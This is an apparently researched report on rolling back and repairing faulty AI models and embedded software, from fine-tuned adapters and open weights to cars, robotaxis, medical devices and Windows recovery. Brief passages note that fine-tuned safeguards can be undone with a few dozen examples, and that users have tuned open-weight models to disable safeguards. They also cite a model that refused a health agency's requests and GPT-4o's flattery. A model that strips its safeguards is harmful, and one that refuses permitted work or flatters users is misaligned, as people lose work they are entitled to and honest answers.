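A customer's *BA* may not work well with a corrected *W*, because training adjusted it to make up for the shortcomings of the original *W*. Imagine a model with a single weight. The job needs a value of 3 and the base model has 2, so training produces an adapter of +1. If a corrected base has 2.8, the old adapter brings the total to 3.8, which is further from 3 than the new base alone. A real model adds up millions of such corrections, and the result may be anything from slightly worse answers to nonsense. If the new base has matrices of a different size, the adapter won't load at all.

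Google requires new adapters for every new version of Gemini Nano, although it can add a new adapter to an existing base model. Correcting the base means retraining its adapters and delivering them with the corrected version. Going back to an older base also means going back to its adapters.

Apple set the same rule when it opened its on-device model to outside app developers in 2025. Google and Apple can retrain their own adapters before they release a new base model, but only the developer of a note-taking app can retrain that app's adapter. If that developer has gone out of business, the adapter will probably never be retrained.

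### Repairing a fine-tuned model

To repair its model, the insurer has to learn of the fault, find everything it built on the faulty base, obtain a corrected base, repeat the training, test the result and put it into service. A delay at any of these steps can delay the rest.

A provider can write to the customers who pay for its hosted models, but someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no dealings with the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports on an investigation by two US House committees into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. If one of those developers found a fault and announced it, the companies' engineers would have to notice the announcement themselves.

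They would then have to work out which of their systems it affected. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Software bought from another company is harder to check. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, a Cursor customer who read about a fault in Moonshot's model would have had little reason to think it affected them.

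The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. Researchers are also developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. People can evade them with some effort, but a company that forgot to record which base model it used would have no reason to evade them.

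A corrected version of the base model may not exist. The developer may have fixed the fault only in a later model, which may be larger, behave differently or come with a new licence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that some Chinese developers' new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

Repeating the training requires the original examples and settings. If the insurer has deleted its 5,000 claims for privacy reasons, it must collect others, and the new model will differ from the old one in other ways besides the corrected fault.

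The new training may also weaken the correction. Developers often correct behaviour with a short round of extra training at the end, which can produce only shallow changes. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current fine-tuned safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. An insurer has no reason to attempt such a deliberate attack, but the accidents that Özcan and colleagues describe suggest that ordinary training can have a similar but milder effect.

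Removing harmful material from the training data before the main training gives more lasting protection than adding defences afterwards. In research by the institute, the University of Oxford and the non-profit group EleutherAI, it was more than ten times as effective at resisting deliberate tampering. But a developer can't use it for a quick repair, because that would mean training the base model again from the start. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for removing whole fields of knowledge than for preventing general tendencies such as toxicity, so it might do little against a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

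The insurer then has to test the whole model, not just its handling of leap days, because retraining may have changed how it sorts other claims. Deploying the new version is comparatively easy if the model runs on the insurer's own servers.

### Fine-tuned models on the provider's servers

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider's records show which base each fine-tuned model uses and who owns it, so tracing the affected models takes much less investigation. The provider can also stop a dangerous fine-tuned model immediately.

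Correcting it is harder. A provider that has kept its customers' training examples could automatically retrain hundreds of models on the new base, but only the customer knows whether a retrained model still does its job. If the provider switches everyone over immediately, the insurer's retrained model may send car claims to the wrong department. If the provider waits for each customer's approval, some customers won't reply and will keep using the faulty version. A reasonable compromise is to offer both versions until a set date, unless the fault is too dangerous to leave the old version running.

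An adapter can't run without its base model, so when the provider retires an old base, customers can no longer use the adapters they trained on it.

### Models that companies run themselves

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. If a new version began giving guests the wrong check-in times, Airbnb could switch every guest back to the previous version without asking Alibaba.

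Whoever holds the weights also decides when to update. Airbnb can test a new Qwen model for as long as it likes, and a bad release can't reach its guests unless Airbnb installs it. It can also keep using an old version for years if it works well, provided it keeps the matching adapter, prompts and software. IANS notes that a downloaded model remains usable even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

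Running a model locally also protects confidential data. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in its 2024 report on open weights that users don't have to share data with the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance.

In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that House committees warned that removing Chinese models, once established, would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The warning concerns national security, but replacing a faulty model would involve much of the same work.

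The estimate of years is based on the history of telecommunications equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove hardware made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks. The committee chairmen give a shorter time for AI models, writing that replacement "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated six months for one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

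Replacement therefore seems likely to take months rather than years for a company that knows which models it is running. The chairmen have a stronger case when they say that adapted and renamed models are much harder to trace than radio equipment. A national replacement effort could still take years because some companies would not discover until late that they had anything to replace.

### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

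Some organisations run models on closed networks, which the developer can't reach. The US military's use of Claude is the best documented case because of a legal dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that it might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

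Anthropic replied that it could not do this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepted its evidence, which the government had not rebutted. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the running copy. The weights don't change by themselves. To correct the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before approving it for use. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Ramasamy similarly said the company could provide updates only with the government's approval.

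The arrangement that prevents Anthropic from sabotaging Claude also prevents it from repairing Claude quickly. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. A monitoring program on the government version scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't intervene. If Claude began misreading map coordinates, Anthropic would depend on the Pentagon to notice and describe the fault, and the Pentagon might not be able to share the classified text that triggered it.

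The court order also mentions a fault in an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025. The model refused some of the public health agency's requests. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

While the Pentagon waits for a new model, it could rewrite the system prompt as a stopgap or return to an earlier version that it had approved and kept, since it controls its own servers. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining the people who use it takes much longer. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its departments up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Returning to an earlier Claude model should be far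 quicker, because staff would already know how to work with it.

The courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic's lack of access settles the question of risk. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". On access, the court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

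Both courts' technical points can be true. Anthropic can't change the copy that the Pentagon has, but the Pentagon needs Anthropic's next version if it wants a correction or an improvement. It can test that version first, and the California court noted that the government had not explained in its record why such tests would be insufficient. Tests might well miss a subtle fault, whether deliberate or accidental, but that is true of any vendor's model. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

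### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic and the Pentagon both know that the Pentagon has Claude. When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, the developer and the users may both lack a complete record of who has copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI could revert its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the website Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

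Even that number doesn't show how many copies exist. An office may download the same file for every new server, or download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Hugging Face can count requests for the file, but it can't track what people do with it afterwards.

The file also has no built-in way to receive updates. Weights are data and do nothing until another program loads them. That program may be able to fetch a newer version, but usually only when the user asks. An open-weight model works just as well without an internet connection.

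The developer also can't stop people from passing copies on. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. No single company can shut off such a download. Removing the file from a website would only affect people who didn't already have it.

In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until someone updated the address in their code. Users who had already downloaded the model kept their copies, and others uploaded a copy to Hugging Face under a different account.

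Taking a faulty model down can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. These measures should work best for ordinary faults. A company whose chatbot misreads dates will install the correction once it hears about it, but people who chose a model for its lack of safeguards won't switch to a safer one. Casper and colleagues report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

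MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* for a government ban on models that fail a safety review. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because others would download the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that users need either a platform such as Hugging Face to obtain the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that American law can reach all of these.

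He overstates the case, since people can share weights through BitTorrent and run smaller models on their own machines. But NTIA also expects legal measures to work better for large or heavily used models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A ban could therefore remove a large faulty model from most businesses, even if many individuals kept copies, but it would not give those businesses a corrected version.

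### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act also lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall that model.

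A developer can withdraw open weights from its own website, but not from other people's. Recalling downloaded copies is harder, because a user who sends back a file still has it. The developer also can't disable copies it can't reach. It can only ask users to stop using them, and it doesn't know who most of those users are.

The definition covers measures that *aim* at these results, so a developer that took down the files, published a warning and wrote to every user it knew of could reasonably say that it had attempted a recall, even if thousands of copies remained in use. An authority could not tell whether the recall had worked, because nobody would know how many copies were still running.

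Licences don't ensure that people stop using faulty copies. A developer can require this in its licence terms, but it has to find a user who ignores the requirement before it can enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite explicit prohibitions in their licence.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It instead encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. Good documentation would also make later repairs easier, because a company that knows exactly which base version it has, and how the developer trained and tested it, can tell much sooner whether a newly announced fault affects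 its own model.

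## How are models built into vehicles, robots and devices restored?

An *embedded model* is built into a product such as a vehicle, a robot, a medical device or a sensor. The product's manufacturer usually knows which units contain the model, whereas a publisher of open weights does not know who has copies. The manufacturer can often send a correction wirelessly, or *over the air*. But the product may be moving, switched off or out of range when the correction is ready, and it may be unusable while it installs the correction.

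### How an update reaches a car

Manufacturers' systems differ, but an over-the-air update to a car usually goes like this:

1. The manufacturer checks its records to see which cars need the update, and puts the file on a server.
2. Each car downloads the file over a mobile network or Wi-Fi and checks that it is genuine and complete.
3. The owner agrees to the installation, unless the manufacturer has made it automatic.
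4. The car installs the software on one or more of its computers, normally while parked.
5. The car restarts those computers and reports its new version to the manufacturer.

A car in an underground garage may have no signal, and one with a nearly flat battery can't safely start installing an update. A delivery van may not stand still long enough during the day. Owners can also dismiss the on-screen update message for weeks. Robots have similar problems. For example, a warehouse robot carrying a pallet has to put it down before it restarts.

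The installation can also fail partway. Clougher (2026) lists flawed downloads among the drawbacks of these updates in *The Upsides And Downsides Of Over-The-Air Software Updates For Modern Cars*. Volkswagen's *OUE7 / SW Level 3.8.11 Dealer Recovery Process*, revised in February 2026, is the procedure dealers follow when a car's update has not succeeded. A car whose installation failed may need to go to a workshop even if the new software had no faults.

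### Tesla's driving software, October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance program, to a limited group of owners testing it. The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, the company cancelled the update within hours on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, went back to the nearest available earlier version, or did both. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily" (NDTV, 2021).

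The fault was in the communication between two of the car's chips. One could enter a low-power sleep while the car was parked in certain modes. After it woke, the neural networks that analyse video on that chip could run less consistently. The system then sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, which could make the car brake for no reason. Replacing only the networks' weights would probably not have helped, because the fault was in the software around them.

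By Sunday evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the corrected version or a later one.

Few cars needed in-person work. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct False FCWs or AEBs* (2021), Tesla told its service centres to check the firmware version on the car's touchscreen and update any car that still had the faulty one. It allowed three minutes for the job.

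Tesla's repair was easier because the cars could still drive and connect to the company's servers, and because their drivers had volunteered to test software and so probably installed new versions quickly. The temporary measure left the cars with less protection in a real emergency, since it turned off automatic emergency braking. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the fault.

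### Jeep hybrids, October 2025

Jeep's faulty update was more dangerous because it could cut power while someone was driving. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep offered an infotainment update to owners of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Bell (2025) reports in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that some owners then lost power on the road and others could not move their cars at all.

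An infotainment update could do this because the car's computers depend on one another. FCA US, which makes Jeeps, reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) that the update could interrupt communication between the module that connects the car to the network and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. That processor might then reset itself, and if this happened while driving, the car could lose drive power without warning.

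Jeep cancelled the update and sent out another on Saturday evening to restore the previous version. Owners had needed to click a message to install the faulty update, but the repair installed automatically if the car was switched on in an area with good mobile coverage. Jeep advised owners to leave the car on for at least ten minutes and then turn it off and on again. By then some owners had already had their cars towed to a dealer, and according to Bell at least a few dealers didn't know that the update had caused the problem.

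FCA US calls its temporary fix "an update to the backend policy", which suggests that it changed the rules on its own servers. This could be the measure Bell describes, if the new rules made the cars go back to the old software. The Drive reports that going back to the old software corrected the fault and was safe because the update contained no critical fixes.

The recall took longer than the rollback. On 14 October NHTSA told FCA US that it had received more than 200 complaints, and two days later the company decided there was a safety defect. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries. In *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), the company told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and prepared a letter telling owners that the final remedy was not yet available and that they would have to book a dealer visit once it was. An owner whose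 Jeep had worked normally since that weekend could therefore still have an open recall in late November.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi company operates its whole fleet, so it doesn't have to find owners or wait for them to agree to an update. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars to fix software related to construction zones. A similar recall of millions of privately owned cars would require notifying the owners by letter.

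But the cars in a fleet also share remote support staff, so one problem can stop many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer.

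Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its operations, so there was no faulty update to undo, and returning to last month's software would presumably have left the requests in place. Waymo suspended the service and remotely told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the fleet's software to give the cars more information about power cuts. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes a Waymo director who said that the cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights in a regional outage.

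These measures didn't move every car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that firefighters or other emergency workers removed at least two of them. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, before the city's hearing, a Waymo representative told California's regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

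The number of stalled cars is uncertain. SFCTA puts it at more than 1,500, but Wang reports that Waymo's data recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped at several dark intersections, so the number of cars may have been much lower. Waymo declined to tell the city how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

Even with enough people on the street, the order in which they free the cars can matter. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a crew might have to move one car before the next could leave. Software that treats each car as independent isn't well suited to working out that order.

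In a similar stoppage on 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless cars run by Baidu's Apollo Go service halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the first cars stalled at 8:57 p.m. and that some left passengers stranded on an expressway. Traffic police, transport officials and company staff went to the scene. There were minor collisions, but the police said nobody was hurt.

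One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, AP reported. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, was told that help was on its way and eventually got out of the car alone. Police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. A software update could have caused the failure, but so could a server fault or a lost connection.

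A robotaxi operator can therefore restore the software more easily than it can recover the cars. If privately owned cars lose power, each has a driver who can push it to the side of the road or call a tow truck. A robotaxi's passenger can leave, and the operator then has to send someone. Restoring the earlier software may let the car drive itself away, but only if the car can still receive it and nothing is blocking its path.

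### How many recalled vehicles get repaired?

On average, about a third of recalled vehicles go unrepaired. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, measured after at least five quarters of reporting. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls as vehicles age. The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives an average of 62.1% for the major manufacturers' recalls from 2018 to 2022.

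NHTSA calculates the rate as

completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

If a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, finds that 10,000 are unavailable and repairs 60,000, its repair rate is 66.7%, not 60%, because the unavailable cars are excluded from the total. Vehicles that the manufacturer inspects and finds don't need a repair also count as repaired. NHTSA has limited ability to check the numbers manufacturers send it.

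These averages combine over-the-air and workshop repairs, and NHTSA doesn't appear to publish a separate average for each. The rate is probably higher for over-the-air repairs, because a car that connects to the manufacturer's servers can receive the correction even if the manufacturer has the wrong address for its owner. US manufacturers have to notify owners by post, and one found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been getting its letters. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year.

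Tesla's 2021 recall reached more than 99.8% of the affected cars within days, but those cars were few and fairly new. A Volvo recall in June 2025 shows that an over-the-air repair can leave some cars unfixed. The cars' brakes could fail downhill in certain driving modes, and Volvo offered a software update over the air or at a dealer. F&I Magazine later reported NHTSA's estimate that about 1,000 of more than 11,000 cars, or roughly 9%, still didn't have the update. NHTSA urged their owners not to drive until they had installed it.

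The Volvo fault also came from a software change. F&I Magazine traces it to an over-the-air repair for an earlier recall of rear-view cameras. CBT News instead reports that the faulty version was available only through dealers. If so, dealers installed it by hand in each car, though most owners could have removed it at home.

Many recalls don't involve software. BizzyCar, which sells recall services, counted 11.1 million recalled vehicles in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, of which 3.1% qualified for an over-the-air fix, down from nearly half in the first quarter. A swing this large probably comes from a few huge recalls, so neither quarter is a good guide to the usual share. In its table of completion rates, NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because vehicle ages and parts supply differ.

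### What vehicle and medical regulators require

In the United States, a vehicle manufacturer can send out a correction before completing the recall paperwork. Tesla began installing its fix on 25 October 2021 and decided the next day to declare a recall.

Many other countries, including EU members and Japan, apply UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. If an update affects something the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type, such as braking, the manufacturer has to get that approval extended before releasing the update. This can delay an urgent correction. Going back to an already approved version should raise fewer questions.

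The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. An update may start only when the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to carry out a possible recovery. The manufacturer must tell the user what the update is for, roughly how long it will take and, afterwards, whether it succeeded. The vehicle must prevent driving during the installation if that would be unsafe.

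A parked car that won't start could count as being in a safe state, even though its owner would need a tow truck. The requirement also deals with failed installations, but Jeep's update seems to have installed successfully on many cars and then caused trouble on the road. Such a rule would not by itself have made those cars go back to the old version.

For medical devices, the main problem is that a change can need the regulator's permission. Suppose a manufacturer sells an AI program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and wants to retrain it every year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can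 make those changes without a new application for each one.

The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, focuses on testing a change before release. A retrained model that misses the plan's performance targets should not go to hospitals. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change made solely to return a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version probably doesn't need a new clearance. A manufacturer that finds a fault in the stroke program after release may therefore be able to restore that version quickly, but it still has to document and test the change.

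Each hospital may then have to install the earlier version itself. Its staff may also need to recheck the scans that the faulty version examined, because reinstalling the earlier version won't reveal the strokes that the faulty one missed.

### Sensors without batteries

The smallest embedded models run on microcontrollers, cheap single-chip computers used in sensors and household appliances. Engineers call this field TinyML. One example is the model that detects a voice assistant's wake phrase. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 2 billion TinyML installations in 2022 and a forecast of 11 billion in 2027.

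Some of these models have no update channel. Rajapakse, Karunanayake and Ahmed (2022), in *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge*, call models *static* if they can't be updated over a network and don't adapt by themselves. Leaving out the radio saves energy, which can justify building a sensor this way. If a static model is faulty, somebody has to reprogram or replace the sensor, which may be hard if it sits under a person's skin, as one sensor in their survey does.

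Devices that do have a radio may have little room for an update. Rajapakse and colleagues describe devices with a few kilobytes to a few hundred kilobytes of working memory and less than 2 megabytes of storage. Chrome's Gemini Nano model, at 4 gigabytes, is about 2,000 times that size. Engineers often convert a tiny model into program code and build it into the device's main program, so correcting the weights can mean replacing the whole program. The wireless links are also often slow and unreliable.

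Battery-free sensors are the hardest to restore. They collect energy from light, heat or vibration, store a little of it in a capacitor, and shut down whenever it runs out. An ordinary reading may take so little energy that these shutdowns hardly matter. An update takes longer, so the power may fail partway through, and a device that can't save its progress has to start again.

The energy that a capacitor of capacitance *C* supplies as its voltage falls from *V*₁ to *V*₂ is

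*E* = ½*C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²)

A 10-millifarad capacitor that falls from 3 volts to 2 volts therefore supplies 25 millijoules. Suppose a restarted update takes 2.5 millijoules by one method and 67.5 millijoules by another. The sensor can finish on a tenth of a charge using the first method, but runs out of energy about 37% of the way through using the second. If it has saved no progress, it starts again at the next charge and stops at about the same point, so it may never finish unless it collects much more energy while working.

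Whether an update succeeds depends on the available energy as well as the method. In bright sunlight, a solar-powered sensor might collect energy as fast as it uses it and complete even the energy-intensive update. The same sensor in a dim corridor might fail day and night. A manufacturer that tests an update with a steady power supply would not see this problem.

Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss several ways to help such devices survive an interrupted update. One is *update-aware checkpointing*, in which the device records its progress in memory that keeps its contents without power, so it can resume from that checkpoint when energy returns. With three checkpoints spread through the update, even the 67.5-millijoule update could finish over several charges. Saving a checkpoint also takes energy, so saving too often wastes some of the device's small supply.

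Another is a fault-tolerant *bootloader*, the small program that runs first when a device starts. If the power failed halfway through an update, the main program may be part old and part new. The bootloader has to detect this and continue the repair without running the damaged program. If the update has damaged the bootloader too, the sensor can't repair itself, however much energy it collects. Rajapakse and colleagues put the price of a microcontroller at about a dollar, so most of the cost of replacing the sensor would probably come from sending someone to find it.

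## Which engineering measures bring endpoints closer to central rollback?

Most of the cost of repairing an endpoint comes from sending a person to it. Vendors and IT departments can avoid many of these visits, but only if they prepare before the faulty update goes out. A fault is easiest to stop before most devices have received it.

### Staged rollout

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released its new patterns to all its customers at once. The company says it relied on tests from March, the program that checks channel files, and the success of earlier patterns of the same type.

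Since then the company has released such content in stages. A new pattern goes first to a *canary* group, a small set of computers that should reveal a fault early. If they stay healthy, CrowdStrike releases the pattern to a wider ring of computers and gathers data on crashes, false alarms and speed before moving to the next ring. If it finds a problem, it rolls the pattern back. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical servers, or pin their machines to one version of the content.

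Sending the update to a small canary group first would probably have prevented the July 2024 outage. The bad file crashed computers so soon after it arrived that the fault would have shown up in that group almost immediately. If the group had contained 1,000 computers, at most 1,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The monitoring would have had to treat missing data as a warning, since a crashed computer stops sending data.

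Staged rollout is much weaker against rare faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of computers and the ring has *n* computers chosen at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a rollout ring of 1,000 computers has a 9.5% chance of revealing it, and a ring of 30,000 has a 95% chance. No ring of any size will reveal a fault in handling 29 February if the rollout is in March, and a model that flatters its users may score well on every automatic measure.

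With security software, waiting also leaves computers in the last ring without protection against a new attack until they get the update. If a customer pins the content and forgets about it, their computers go without that protection for even longer.

Customers could already delay updates to the sensor's AI models in 2024, because CrowdStrike builds them into each release of the sensor program.

### Two system slots

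If a bad update gets through anyway, the device may be able to go back by itself. Many Android phones have two sets of system partitions, called slot A and slot B. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that the running system leaves the unused slot alone during normal operation, so the old version is still there if the new one fails. An update goes like this:

1. The phone runs from slot A while the updater writes the new version to slot B.
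2. The updater marks slot B as the one to use, and the phone restarts.
3. The bootloader tries slot B a limited number of times.
4. If the new system starts and passes its checks, the phone marks slot B as successful.
5. If the attempts run out first, the bootloader marks slot B as unbootable and returns to slot A.

The owner may never know that this happened, because Google's updater typically doesn't announce it.

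The same two-slot arrangement on Windows would probably not have helped in July 2024. According to the Android Open Source Project, the bootloader abandons a slot only if the phone has not yet marked it as successful. Most of the computers that crashed had been running the same copy of Windows for weeks, so that copy would already have been marked. CrowdStrike's file also arrived separately from any system update. If the sensor had kept its files outside the two slots, where Android keeps app data, both slots would have loaded the bad file.

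Applying the same idea inside the sensor could have helped. After a few crashes in a row, the sensor would start without the newest content. CrowdStrike has since built a similar feature, Sensor Self-Recovery, which detects a crash loop and automatically switches the system to a safe mode. But an attacker could crash a computer on purpose to weaken its protection, so administrators need to be told about every switch.

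Another approach is to keep security products out of the kernel, so that an invalid read crashes one program instead of the whole computer. Microsoft is building a platform for this. CrowdStrike has said it will consider moving functions to it only if they work at least as well there. The company argues that kernel access remains critical because attackers also operate in the kernel.

### Remote flags

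A vendor can also keep the old code in an update and switch between old and new remotely. Microsoft calls its version *Known Issue Rollback*. Many changes in a monthly Windows update have a flag, a setting that determines which code Windows runs. The new code normally runs, but if a fix causes serious trouble, Microsoft changes the setting in the cloud and PCs go back to the old code for that fix only. According to The Windows Club, the change takes effect at the next restart.

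If a faulty fix has no flag, an organisation must either go without the whole update, which Microsoft notes leaves it less secure, or put up with the fault until Microsoft corrects it. Home PCs receive the rollback automatically, but according to Microsoft's *New resource on Known Issue Rollback (KIR) for Windows update management* (2025), IT departments must apply a specific policy to the computers they manage.

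A flag would have done little for the computers that crashed in July 2024, because a computer has to stay up long enough to fetch the new setting, just as those computers had to stay up long enough to fetch the corrected file. Flags suit faults that leave the machine working, such as a model writing bad summaries.

Flags also make testing harder. Twenty independent flags allow more than a million combinations of old and new code, too many to test. And because flags are configuration sent to every machine, as CrowdStrike's faulty file was, a careless change to one can cause an outage.

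### Quick Machine Recovery

Microsoft designed Quick Machine Recovery for computers that can't start. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes the process:

1. Windows fails to start several times, and the computer detects this.
2. The computer starts the Windows Recovery Environment, the small repair system from which technicians deleted CrowdStrike's file by hand.
3. The recovery environment connects to the network.
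4. It searches Windows Update for a fix and, if there is one, downloads and applies it.
5. The computer restarts. If Windows still fails, the process repeats from step 2.

Quick Machine Recovery can only apply fixes that Microsoft has already published. Ameser (2025) explains in *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows* that Microsoft analyses crash data from the affected computers, and a response team then develops and tests a repair. Miller (2025) points out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages* that the tool doesn't return a PC to an earlier state.

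The default setting is weak because the computer searches for a repair only once, then offers the user other recovery options. A PC that crashed at 04:15 on 19 July 2024 would have found nothing, because nobody had written a repair yet. The user could have searched again later from the recovery menu, but only if they knew about that option. Administrators can instead make the computer keep searching, and Ameser recommends an interval of 30 minutes and a limit of 72 hours. If Microsoft had published a fix at noon, a PC with those settings would have found it by 12:30 without anyone attending to it.

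The feature also has the following limits:

- **Windows version.** PCs need Windows 11 version 24H2, in a build from 2025 or later. For servers, Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* announced a preview in November 2026. It covers Windows Server 2025 machines connected to Azure Arc, Microsoft's service for managing computers outside its own cloud.
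- **Network.** The recovery environment can use a cable or a Wi-Fi network with a shared WPA or WPA2 password. Many offices give each employee or computer its own Wi-Fi credentials instead, and those networks don't qualify. Petri's *Ignite 2025* reports that Microsoft plans to add more networking support.
- **Edition.** The search for fixes is on by default in Windows Home, and in Windows Pro if no organisation manages the PC. It is off in the Enterprise and Education editions and on managed Pro machines. Some of Microsoft's other pages describe it as off on Pro generally, probably because the default for unmanaged Pro machines changed later.

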